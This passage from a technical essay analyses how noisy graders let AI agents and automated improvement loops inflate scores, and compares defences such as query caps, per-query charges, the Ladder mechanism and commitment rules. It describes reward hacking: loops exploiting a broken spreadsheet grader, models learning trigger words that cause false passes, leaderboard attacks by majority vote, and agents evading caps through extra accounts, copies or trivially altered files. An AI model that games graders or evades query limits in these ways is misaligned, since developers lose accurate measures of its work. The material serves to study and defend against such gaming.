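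The three models that re-tested most had an exploration loss of 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for the guessing rule. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, so they rarely picked one because of a lucky reading, but they measured too few. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign.

The models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-testing when every reading was exact, so they weren't really responding to noise. Giving them a running summary of their results changed that share by at most five percentage points, as did explaining how the candidates' values were related. A list of ten untried candidates worked much better, and on GB1 it raised the value of the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because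 they run short of new ideas. Re-testing in a log is therefore not proof of either caution or score shopping.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored about as well as the guessing rule, but had a selection loss of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the rule. In 78% of its campaigns on the grid, it had measured its final choice only once. This is the winner's curse from best-of-n selection. The agent's score depended on the true value, so trusting a lucky reading hurt it. The behavior looks like a mistake about noise rather than an attempt to exploit it. More thinking did not prevent the mistake, and the model sometimes wrote over 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round.

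The right amount of re-testing depends on how close the best candidates are in score. On the grid, the top ten differ by less than a third of the noise's standard deviation, so a single reading often puts them in the wrong order. On GB1, they are spread over about three standard deviations, and the guessing rule did best with almost no re-testing. An agent that re-tests 14% of the time can therefore re-test too little on one problem and too much on another.

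Karim and Keon also checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could have corrected its mistake at the end. They replayed its campaigns on the grid and used the last four measurements to re-test its leading candidates. This recovered at most about 23% of the selection loss, because by then the model had dozens of candidates with only one reading each. They recommend that an agent like this re-test a leading candidate in every round and the top few again at the end.

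## What happens when an automated improvement loop keeps every lucky score?

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes chose a worse protein because it relied on one lucky reading. An automated improvement loop can make that mistake in every round, and each round starts from the result of the last. In such a loop, as in autoresearch, a language model proposes a change to a prompt, a program or a skill (written instructions for a type of task). A grader scores the changed version, and the loop keeps the change only if the score is higher than the current version's. The loop therefore accumulates lucky scores even if no agent is trying to get them.

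### Why the recorded score climbs

Suppose the loop tests changes to a prompt that produces essays like the one in the running example, and none of the changes has any effect. Each new score is then another grade of the same prompt. If the loop stores the winning score and compares every new version with it, the stored score after nine changes is the best of ten, which averages 77.7.

That record then blocks real improvements. A new version with a true quality of 73 has only a 21% chance of beating it. If the loop regraded the current version before each comparison, the chance would be 66%.

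Regrading the current version removes the inflated record, but the loop would still accept half of all useless changes because they got lucky scores. The average recorded gain per round, counting rejections as zero, would be 5/√π, or 2.8 points. Someone who added up the gains from ten rounds would report an improvement of 28 points in a prompt that was no better.

The changes can also lower true quality, say by 0.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 2. The loop accepts good changes slightly more often than bad ones, but only just enough to offset the average harm. It would record a gain of 2.7 points per round, but true quality would not improve.

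### The Resolution Hypothesis

Zeng and colleagues tested whether real loops behave like this. They hypothesized that loops stall because the scores are too noisy to identify the better proposals, not because all the proposals are bad. They did 1,030 independent runs covering seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, though not every combination. The methods change the model's prompts, skills, memories or harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), but not its weights.

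Zeng and colleagues re-examined 32 runs of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. During each run, the loop had scored every version once on 18 validation tasks. The researchers scored the versions again, eight times per task. The loops had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. With the new scores, the average change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4 points.

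Luck alone could account for most of the recorded gains. The noise in scores on the benchmark's 53 test tasks typically has a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6 to 7 points on 18 tasks. Each run produced fewer than four distinct versions on average, and the best of four scores is about one standard deviation too high.

To study the selection step alone, the researchers generated 100 skills and tested them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selector given one attempt with each skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin flip. The selection rules used by GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, given two attempts, did so 48.6% of the time. Language-model judges that read the full record of an attempt scored between 45% and 49%. The test is hard because one attempt at one task gives only a pass or a fail, and many pairs tie. A loop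 that adds up results over 18 tasks has more evidence for its choice.

The other half of the hypothesis is that good proposals exist. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the estimated success rate rose from 49.2% for a random skill to 61.8% for the best skill on each task. Most of that rise is the winner's curse, since choosing the top scorer on each task from a simulated pool of equally good skills gave 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are the evidence for real differences between skills. Zeng and colleagues also highlight one skill that beat the pool's average by 8.3 points across ten tasks, but this is less convincing. With 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could be expected to lead by almost 10 points.

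Averaging 16 validation scores for each candidate, instead of using one, raised SkillOpt-Lite's average final test score over 16 runs from 61.4% to 64.4%, and its best run's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single scores, an ordinary candidate would sometimes get a very high score by luck, and the run would stall because no later candidate could beat it. Averaging requires 16 times as much validation, however. The PACE acceptance test, a separate proposal, is designed for repeated noisy comparisons like these.

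### How many runs it takes to compare two methods

The same noise makes it hard to tell which improvement method is best. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

independent runs. Here σ is the standard deviation of the grading noise, and τ is the standard deviation of true quality between the results of separate runs. In nine papers about such methods, the new method's median lead over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. None of the 171 results behind that figure came with an error estimate. On Terminal-Bench, the combined standard deviation is typically 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point lead takes 23 runs of each method.

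| Benchmark | Runs needed if each result is graded once | Runs needed with many gradings of each result |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 |

Regrading helps most on Terminal-Bench because most of the variation there is grading noise. If four methods were each run once and graded once on Terminal-Bench, the comparison would identify the best one 33% of the time, versus 25% for a random guess.

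### Why loops find shortcuts

If noise hides small improvements, a loop should mainly find large ones. This fits the finding that most of the large reported gains came from flaws in the graders. In the clearest example, SpreadsheetBench, the grader released with one method read every formula as an empty cell, so telling the agent to write plain values raised scores by about 30 points. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this trick. After the researchers repaired the grader, the trick still added about 6 points, because some formulas used functions that the new grader couldn't evaluate. But that gain amounts to two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and 2 of 12 new runs kept the trick.

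Loops can find large, real improvements in the same way. In ALFWorld, two methods that edit the harness raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and changing only this setting in one run raised the score by 29 points. On HotpotQA, where questions require several documents, a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because the agent had got better at finding the right articles.

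Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only models with frozen weights, tested individual candidates only on Terminal-Bench, and re-evaluated recorded gains for only two methods and two models. They also note that loops that improve programs with repeatable scores, such as code for graphics chips, have made steady gains.

### Other studies of self-improving agents

Other studies from 2026 also found little improvement on Terminal-Bench, but larger gains elsewhere. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tuned the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

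The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent scored 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. Each score counts the best result reached during a run, so all four may include some luck. But both approaches had the same budget, and the gaps are large and averaged over 25 games. On five other games, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points, averaged over two runs, which is much weaker evidence.

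*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 evolved agents eight times each. Eleven were more reliable than the original agent. The four largest gains, of 5.2 to 6.6 points, were all on a set of 97 banking tasks. These gains are about three times the standard error, so they are probably real. However, the 27 tasks that the loops never used, 28% of the set, account for only about 13% of those gains, so the improvement carried over only partly to new tasks.

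Each of the 16 agents also failed all eight attempts at some task that the original had solved at least once. Some of these losses may be noise. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes two sets of eight attempts, exactly one set will include a success almost half the time.

Smaller studies are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) report that a prompt improved by GEPA scored 54.5% after they added new tasks, below the original agent's 56.8%. With two attempts per task, the percentages imply 44 attempts, so the scores differ by one successful attempt. The prompt's growth from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks, is better evidence of overfitting. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for a company whose own method came first in the comparison.

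Task order can matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined agents that store written lessons as they work through a series of tasks. Performance fell by 4.5% when the tasks came in random order, instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

Loops that improve training programs seem to make more real progress. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analyzed public logs of a system that tries to improve published machine-learning code. The share of changes that raised the score fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Any rise counted as a success, so some of the late successes may be luck. But if every change were useless, the sixth would beat the best earlier score only one time in seven, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the late successes.

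Ji and Ding also ran an autoresearch loop five times, for 100 experiments each. The ordinary loop improved a small language model's validation score by 7.1% on average. A version that used a record of similar past attempts to compare several ideas before running one improved it by 10.7%. In the nanoGPT speedruns, noise was only about 0.04% of the loss. If noise is similar here, luck would improve the best of a hundred scores by about 0.1%, so nearly all of the improvement would be real. Accepting every higher score can therefore work well with a precise grader, even though it fails on a noisy test of agents.

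### Why noise on a single submission mainly slows training

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, called policy gradient,

expected adjustment = average of (score × g)

where g is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. Suppose each answer gets one score, and the noise in that score averages zero whatever the answer is. Then the noise contributes

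average of (noise × g) = 0

A lucky score makes a poor answer more likely, but unlucky scores make equally poor answers less likely, so the expected adjustment is the same as it would be without noise. Individual adjustments vary more, so training needs more answers to make the same progress, roughly twice as many if noise varies as much as quality does.

An improvement loop makes a permanent choice after each score, so random errors don't cancel as they do over the many small adjustments of training. Bias doesn't cancel even in training, so a model will still learn to write long essays if the judge prefers them.

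### How training could teach resubmission

The noise no longer cancels out if the model can submit several times and its reward is the highest score. In the running example, noise then adds an average of 2.8 points to the reward for two submissions and 7.7 points for ten. Because resubmitting raises the average reward, training makes it more likely, even if the model doesn't understand that the grader is noisy.

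Keeping the highest score also weakens the reward for real improvement. Suppose the model has submitted an essay with a true quality of 70 and can submit once more. Submitting an identical copy raises its expected reward to 72.8. Submitting a revision that is truly 2 points better raises it to 73.9, only 1.1 points more than the copy. If revising takes much more work than copying, training may favor copying.

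If the reward is a pass instead of a score, resubmitting helps most when the work is just below the pass mark. For essays like the one in the running example, a model that always tries ten times gets nine times as much reward as one that tries once. A model would therefore learn to resubmit fastest if it trained on tasks slightly too hard for it.

This prediction follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments below don't test it because they score each answer only once. They show how well the claim about single submissions holds in practice.

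### Graders that make unequal errors

When a grader only passes or fails answers, its errors can't average zero for every answer, because a wrong answer can only be overrated and a right one underrated. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that what matters is

J = (chance that a right answer passes) − (chance that a wrong answer passes)

If J is positive, right answers earn more than wrong ones on average, and the model should improve, though more slowly when J is small. If J is zero, the model has nothing to learn from the grades, and if J is negative, training makes it worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs while adding artificial errors to the grading. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

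Two graders with the same J can still train a model at different speeds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that with J at 0.3, Rad's model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% with no errors.

This difference may come from how training scales the scores. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average gap between right and wrong answers then becomes J divided by that standard deviation. Suppose 10% of answers are right. A grader that passes 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives a gap of 0.89. One that passes 90% and 60% gives a gap of only 0.62, because its scores vary more. When most answers are right, the second grader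 gives the larger gap.

### What normalization does to noise

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting an average that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected adjustment unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation alters it. If a group's answers are almost equally good, most of the differences between their scores are noise, and the division makes them as large as the differences in any other group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that questions whose answers get similar scores can therefore produce very noisy adjustments. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when a reward model gave noisy numerical scores, but made little difference in mathematics with exact pass-or-fail grading.

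Normalization also makes the pattern of errors matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple programming problems and reversed some of the test results at random. When they reversed the results of entire groups 20% of the time, the final score was within a point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, though the margin of error allows a loss of almost 3 points. Reversing a whole group flips the direction of its adjustment without changing the size, so the more numerous correct groups outweigh the reversed ones. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of only 10%, it cut the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, though this comes from just two runs.

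Gupta and Joshi conclude that random grading errors mostly slow learning, but they found exceptions. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when the grading was reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but another collapsed at an error rate of 30%. In practice, training stops after a fixed budget, so slower learning often means a worse final model.

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction that recovers unbiased adjustments from randomly corrupted rewards. Resubmitting answers would make such a correction inaccurate, because it changes the error rates. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, J, the difference between those rates, is 0.85. If each answer is graded ten times independently and the best result counts, the grader passes nearly all right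 answers and 40% of wrong ones, and J falls to 0.60. Extra gradings can raise J if the grader's main fault is failing good work, but the developer would still need to know how many there were to correct for the errors.

### When a model can learn to trigger false passes

Grading errors do the most damage when the model can cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which the grader passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

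Training does not always amplify a grader's weaknesses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false passes that incomplete test suites give in practice. Close to half of the reward from these false passes went to programs with real bugs, but training did not make such programs more common.

A trigger is also harder to learn if it works only some of the time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a trigger word that worked 80% of the time delayed learning considerably but no longer caused a complete collapse. When the word worked 50% of the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. Correct answers passed more than 50% of the time, so the model could get more reward by solving the problems.

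Rewarding the best of several submissions could remove this protection. If a trigger has an independent 50% chance of working each time, an answer that contains it has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four submissions. The model would then get more reward from the trigger than from an honest answer that is right 85.6% of the time, unless it used its extra submissions to try different solutions.

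## How far does limiting or charging for grader queries help?

If extra submissions help an agent exploit a grader, a developer can try capping the number of queries, charging for each one, or revealing less in each reply.

### Choosing a query budget

A query budget is a cap on how many times an agent may ask the grader. If some work has a chance p of a false pass on each independent grading, its chance of at least one in k gradings is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To keep this at or below a chosen level a, the developer needs

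(1 − p)^k ≥ 1 − a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the largest safe budget:

k = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − p), rounded down

If p is 1% and the developer will accept a risk a of 5%, the budget comes to 5.1, so the agent can have five tries. When a and p are both small, the budget is roughly a/p.

But p depends on the quality of the work, which the developer doesn't know. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with a pass mark of 80 and a noise standard deviation of 5.

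| True quality | Chance of a pass on each try | Largest budget for a 5% risk | Largest budget for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.13% | 37 | 165 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 2 | 9 |
| 75 | 16% | none | 1 |
| 79 | 42% | none | none |

Limiting tries doesn't solve the problem for borderline essays, because the chance of a false pass is already too high on the first try. Only a more precise judge or a higher pass mark would help, although a false pass also matters less when the essay is nearly good enough.

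A cap prevents false passes better than it prevents inflated scores. Cutting tries from 100 to 10 reduces the essay's chance of passing from 90% to 21%, but lowers the expected best score only from 82.5 to 77.7.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) describes a competition with caps like this, in which an AI agent writes game-playing programs. By default, the agent gets 16 evaluations against the full pool of opponents and 128 small matches, and its highest official rating counts. If the ratings are partly random, submitting the same program 16 times would raise its score by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations of the noise.

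### Charging for each query

Suppose instead that each query costs c points, and the agent wants the highest possible score after subtracting the cost. If its best score so far is s, another grading X helps only if it beats s. The agent should therefore continue as long as the average of max(X − s, 0) is more than c. This expected improvement shrinks as s rises, and s never falls, so once a query isn't worth its price, no later query will be. The agent stops at the first score above V, where

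average of max(X − V, 0) = c

Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, give this rule for a buyer who pays to view each house, and note that it is optimal for any distribution with a finite variance. For the essay, the equation becomes

5 × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))] = c, with z = (V − 70)/5

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw is below z. Each query has a 1 − Φ(z) chance of beating V, so the agent makes 1/(1 − Φ(z)) queries on average.

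| Price per query (points) | Stops at first score above | Average number of queries | Average final score, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.5 | 1.2 | 71.6 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 74.5 | 5.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.05 | 79.7 | 38 | 81.6 |
| 0.005 | 83.6 | 304 | 85.1 |

A penalty of half a point per query limits the agent to about five queries, but its final score is still 7 points too high on average. Even with a penalty of 5 points per query, the agent will query the grader again if its first score is below 65.5.

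If the agent only needs a pass, each try is worth p times the value of a pass, however many tries have already failed. Suppose a pass is worth 100 points. With any charge above 2.3 points per try, the essay with a true quality of 70 would not be worth submitting. An essay with a true quality of 85 would still be well worth submitting, since it needs only 1.2 tries on average. A charge can therefore discourage weak work without blocking good work, provided that the agent has some idea of how good its work is. But an essay with a true quality of 79 would be worth submitting at any charge below 42 points per try.

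Charging for queries can also make real work more attractive than regrading. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows that when options differ, a searcher should give each one a reservation price and try the option with the highest first. An option's reservation price is the best score so far at which trying it would only just be worth the cost. Suppose writing a new essay takes effort that the agent values at half a point, and new essays have true qualities averaging 70 with a standard deviation of 5. If queries cost 0.1 points, the reservation price is 78.3 for regrading and 77.0 for a new essay, so the agent regrades. If queries cost 0.5 points, the reservation prices are 74.5 and 75.0, so it writes a new essay.

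Charging for queries works only if the agent takes the price into account. If its developer pays the bill and rewards it only for its score, the charge gives the agent no reason to make fewer queries.

### Learning the hidden answers from scores

Many leaderboards score every submission on the same hidden questions. Resubmitting an identical file then gives an identical score, so the agent has no fresh noise to exploit. But the agent can still learn a little about the hidden answers from each score and combine this information across many scores.

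*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept sheets are right slightly more often than wrong on the hidden questions, and voting amplifies this advantage. With k sheets and n questions, the final score beats 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n).

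Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated a version that also uses the low-scoring sheets by reversing their answers. About 1,000 submissions raised the score on a 1,000-question test from 50% to 80%. Keeping the best of 1,000 random sheets would give about 55%. Both methods would still get 50% on new questions.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's defense is to tell each team only about clear improvements. Their Ladder mechanism handles each submission in four steps:

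1. Score the submission on the hidden questions.
2. Compare the result with the score currently displayed for that team.
3. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, such as 0.01, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and display it.
4. Otherwise, display the old score again.

The attack now fails because most random sheets produce no new information. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the displayed score is very likely to stay within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the team's best submission, however the team uses the feedback. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow much faster with the number of submissions k, like √(k/n).

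The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. With a step of 0.01, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times. Even after a million submissions, the team has learned only when those rises happened and how big they were. This limits how many different submissions the feedback could lead to, and a large enough test is unlikely to give any of them a badly wrong score.

Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by requiring an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a real competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because this competition had little overfitting to begin with, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams but doesn't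 show that they need it.

Zheng later showed that an attacker can defeat the self-adjusting version of the Ladder by starting with an answer sheet that is half ones and half zeros, then swapping one pair of answers at a time. Zheng also estimated that the fixed-step version would need about a million test questions to guarantee an error of 0.01, though the Ladder may do better in practice.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) described an attack on the Ladder by someone who already knows the answers to some easy questions. The attacker uses those answers to keep each random sheet's score close to the displayed score, so that the Ladder keeps giving feedback. Hardt also proved that if a leaderboard displays scores close to the actual test scores, it cannot guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed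 score, which improves the rate to about n^(−2/5). In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the majority-vote attack. With n = 10,000 questions, that is 3 percentage points, which could easily change the order of the top entries.

The Ladder also does little about noise that changes each time a single piece of work is graded. Suppose it displays the essay judge's scores in steps of 5 points. If the displayed score is 75 or lower, the first grading above 80 will raise it to at least 80. A hundred resubmissions would still get the essay past the mark at least 90% of the time. The Ladder's guarantee depends on averaging over many test items, and this case has only one.

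### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a related method for an analyst with two datasets. The analyst can use the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

For each query, such as the accuracy of a model, Thresholdout calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more, the analyst has probably overfitted the training set, so Thresholdout returns the holdout answer with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. Only answers that reveal something new about the holdout therefore use up the budget, and when it runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

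To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. No model can predict random labels more than 50% of the time. They chose 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. On an ordinary holdout, its accuracy appeared to be over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and its answers were accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

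The guarantee is that every answer is very likely to be close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size, n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n². An analyst who overfits constantly will soon use up the budget. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

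More general protection is computationally limited. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n data points to accurately answer more than about n² queries from an adversary who chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

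### How Baidu evaded a cap

Caps also fail if the agent or its developer can get more accounts. The ImageNet challenge, an image-recognition competition, allowed two test submissions a week in 2015. According to ImageNet (2015), a team at the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 in five days. One account could have made about 48 submissions over the whole period.

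The organizers said the extra submissions let the team pick the luckiest of many similar systems and use the test data to decide what to work on next. They asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologized for what the team called a mistake but later denied breaking any rules, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). Baidu reportedly dismissed Wu.

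The advantage from luck was probably small. The Register (2015) gives error rates of 4.58% for Baidu, 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard deviation of Baidu's error rate was about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good systems had independent luck, the best would look 0.18 points better than average, compared with 0.15 points for the best of 48. Similar systems share much of their luck, so the real figures would be lower. This calculation excludes any benefit from using the test data to guide research, which could have been larger.

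Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder. Zheng's bound on its error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and a team that opens a new account for every submission gets the same feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a version that compares each submission with the scores at every rank on the leaderboard, instead of with the team's own best score, so it doesn't matter who submitted it.

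AI agents can evade a cap in the same way if they can start copies of themselves or obtain new access keys. A cap on each file is even easier to evade, because adding a blank line makes the file count as new. An effective cap has to cover every agent working for the same developer on the same task.

### Why heavily used tests often remain reliable

Despite these attacks, repeated submissions seem to do little harm in ordinary competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. If teams were overfitting the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

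In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The most popular competition had 35,247 submissions and no sign of substantial overfitting. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four of these had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth had improperly split data.

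Test size explains much of the difference between these results and the attacks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples, which keeps the standard deviation of an accuracy score to half a percentage point or less. One of the outliers had only 90 public examples, so its standard deviation could be about 5 points, as in the running example. The Baidu case is also consistent with this, because the gap between leading teams may be even smaller than the little that luck adds on a large test.

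The other reason is that most people submit real attempts at the task. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether AI agents do too. Claude agents developed models for eight machine-learning tasks, using repeated scores from a validation set. The models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on data the agents never saw. Another agent then tried to reproduce each improvement from a description of at most 32 tokens, without access to the validation set. The reproduction came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. Such a short description can't contain much about the quirks of the validation set, so the improvements were probably real.

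When the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data in 38 of 102 cases. The low rate of overfitting therefore depends on what agents can see and what their developers ask for.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limits how often teams submit and uses the private score to choose the winner. The competitions also used fixed test data, so they provide no evidence about resubmitting the same essay to a noisy grader.

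### What limits cost honest agents

A strict cap makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its work is improving. Suppose it revises the essay and the new version is truly 2 points better. With one grading of each version, the better one gets the higher score only 61% of the time. With five gradings of each, this rises to 74%, and reaching 95% takes 34 gradings of each. If each query deducted half a point, those 68 gradings would deduct 34 points to confirm a gain of 2.

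Caps also cause good work to fail. An essay with a true quality of 82 deserves to pass, but it fails 34% of the time with one try and 12% of the time with two. Two tries is also the most a cap can allow while keeping the risk of a false pass below 5% for the essay at 70.

Limiting information can do much less harm to the agents' results. Bertran and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stricter form of the Ladder, in which the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, the resulting models did as well on unseen data as those built with full scores, or slightly better. For the classification tasks, they allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements, so only about 14 million sequences of replies could lead to the seventh improvement. With a validation set of 5,000 examples, that was few enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that every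 recorded best score was within 4.7 percentage points of its true value. A more precise calculation reduced the margin to 2.5 points or less.

These validation sets all had at least 5,000 examples, so a reply of "better" usually reflected a real improvement. The same reply from a judge grading a single essay could easily be due to luck.

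## Which rules about which score counts remove the gain?

A developer can also let the agent query the grader but restrict which score it can use. A commitment rule fixes in advance which submission and which score will count. The next table compares several rules on the running example, in which the essay has a true quality of 70, the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the agent can submit the same file up to ten times. The second column is for an agent that tries to get the highest possible score, and the third is for one that only tries to reach the pass mark of 80.

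| Rule | Average score | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The best score counts | 77.7 | 21% |
| The last score counts, and the agent sees each score | 76.4 | 21% |
| The average counts, and the agent decides when to stop | at least 72.0 | 2.4% |
| The first score counts | 70.0 | 2.3% |
| The average of exactly ten scores counts | 70.0 | almost zero |
| The agent names a final version, and one new grading of it counts | 70.0 | 2.3% |

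Many universities count only an applicant's highest admission test score. Vigdor and Clotfelter (2003), in *Retaking the SAT*, studied applicants to three selective universities and found that this policy gives them a large incentive to retake the test. It disadvantages applicants who face higher costs for taking the test or are pessimistic about their ability. Agents could differ in the same ways, so ranking them by best score could partly measure how willing each one is to resubmit.

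Counting only the first score removes the gain from regrading, but it also prevents the agent from using the judge's feedback to improve its work and leaves all the noise of a single grading. If the average of ten scores counts instead, an essay with a true quality of 82 fails 10% of the time, down from 34% with a single score, and an essay with a true quality of 79 passes 26% of the time, down from 42%. Averaging requires ten gradings for every submission.

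### When the last score counts

If the last score counts, the agent can't go back to an earlier one, but it can stop when it gets a high enough score. We can find its best strategy by working backward from the final grading.

Measure scores in standard deviations above the essay's true quality, and let v(n) be the average result when the agent has n gradings left and uses them as well as possible. With one left, it has to accept whatever it gets, so v(1) = 0. With n + 1 left, it sees a score X and can either keep it or continue, which is worth v(n) on average. It should choose whichever is larger, so

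v(n + 1) = average of max(X, v(n))

Write v for v(n). The score is below v with probability Φ(v), and the agent then continues and gets v on average. Scores above v contribute the integral of xφ(x) from v to infinity. This equals φ(v), because the derivative of −φ(x) is xφ(x). Therefore

v(n + 1) = φ(v) + v × Φ(v)

This gives v(2) = 0.40, v(3) = 0.63 and, continuing to ten gradings, v(10) = 1.28, so the average final score is 70 + 5 × 1.28 = 76.4. An agent with ten gradings should keep its first score only if that score is above 76.1. With five gradings left, it should keep any score above 74.6, and with one left, any score above 70.

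Petruccelli (1985), in *Maximin Optimal Stopping for Normally Distributed Random Variables*, credits this strategy to Moser and Guttman. The strategy requires the agent to know the essay's true quality and the size of the noise. Petruccelli also found the strategy with the best guaranteed result for an agent that knows only that the noise is normal and has to learn these two values from the scores. The table converts these results to essay scores.

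| Gradings allowed | Best counts | Last counts, agent knows the distribution | Last counts, agent has to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 |

With ten gradings, an agent that knows the score distribution keeps 83% of the gain it would get if its best score counted. Even an agent that starts without knowing it keeps 61%. If the agent only needs a pass, the rule removes none of the gain, because the agent can stop at its first pass.

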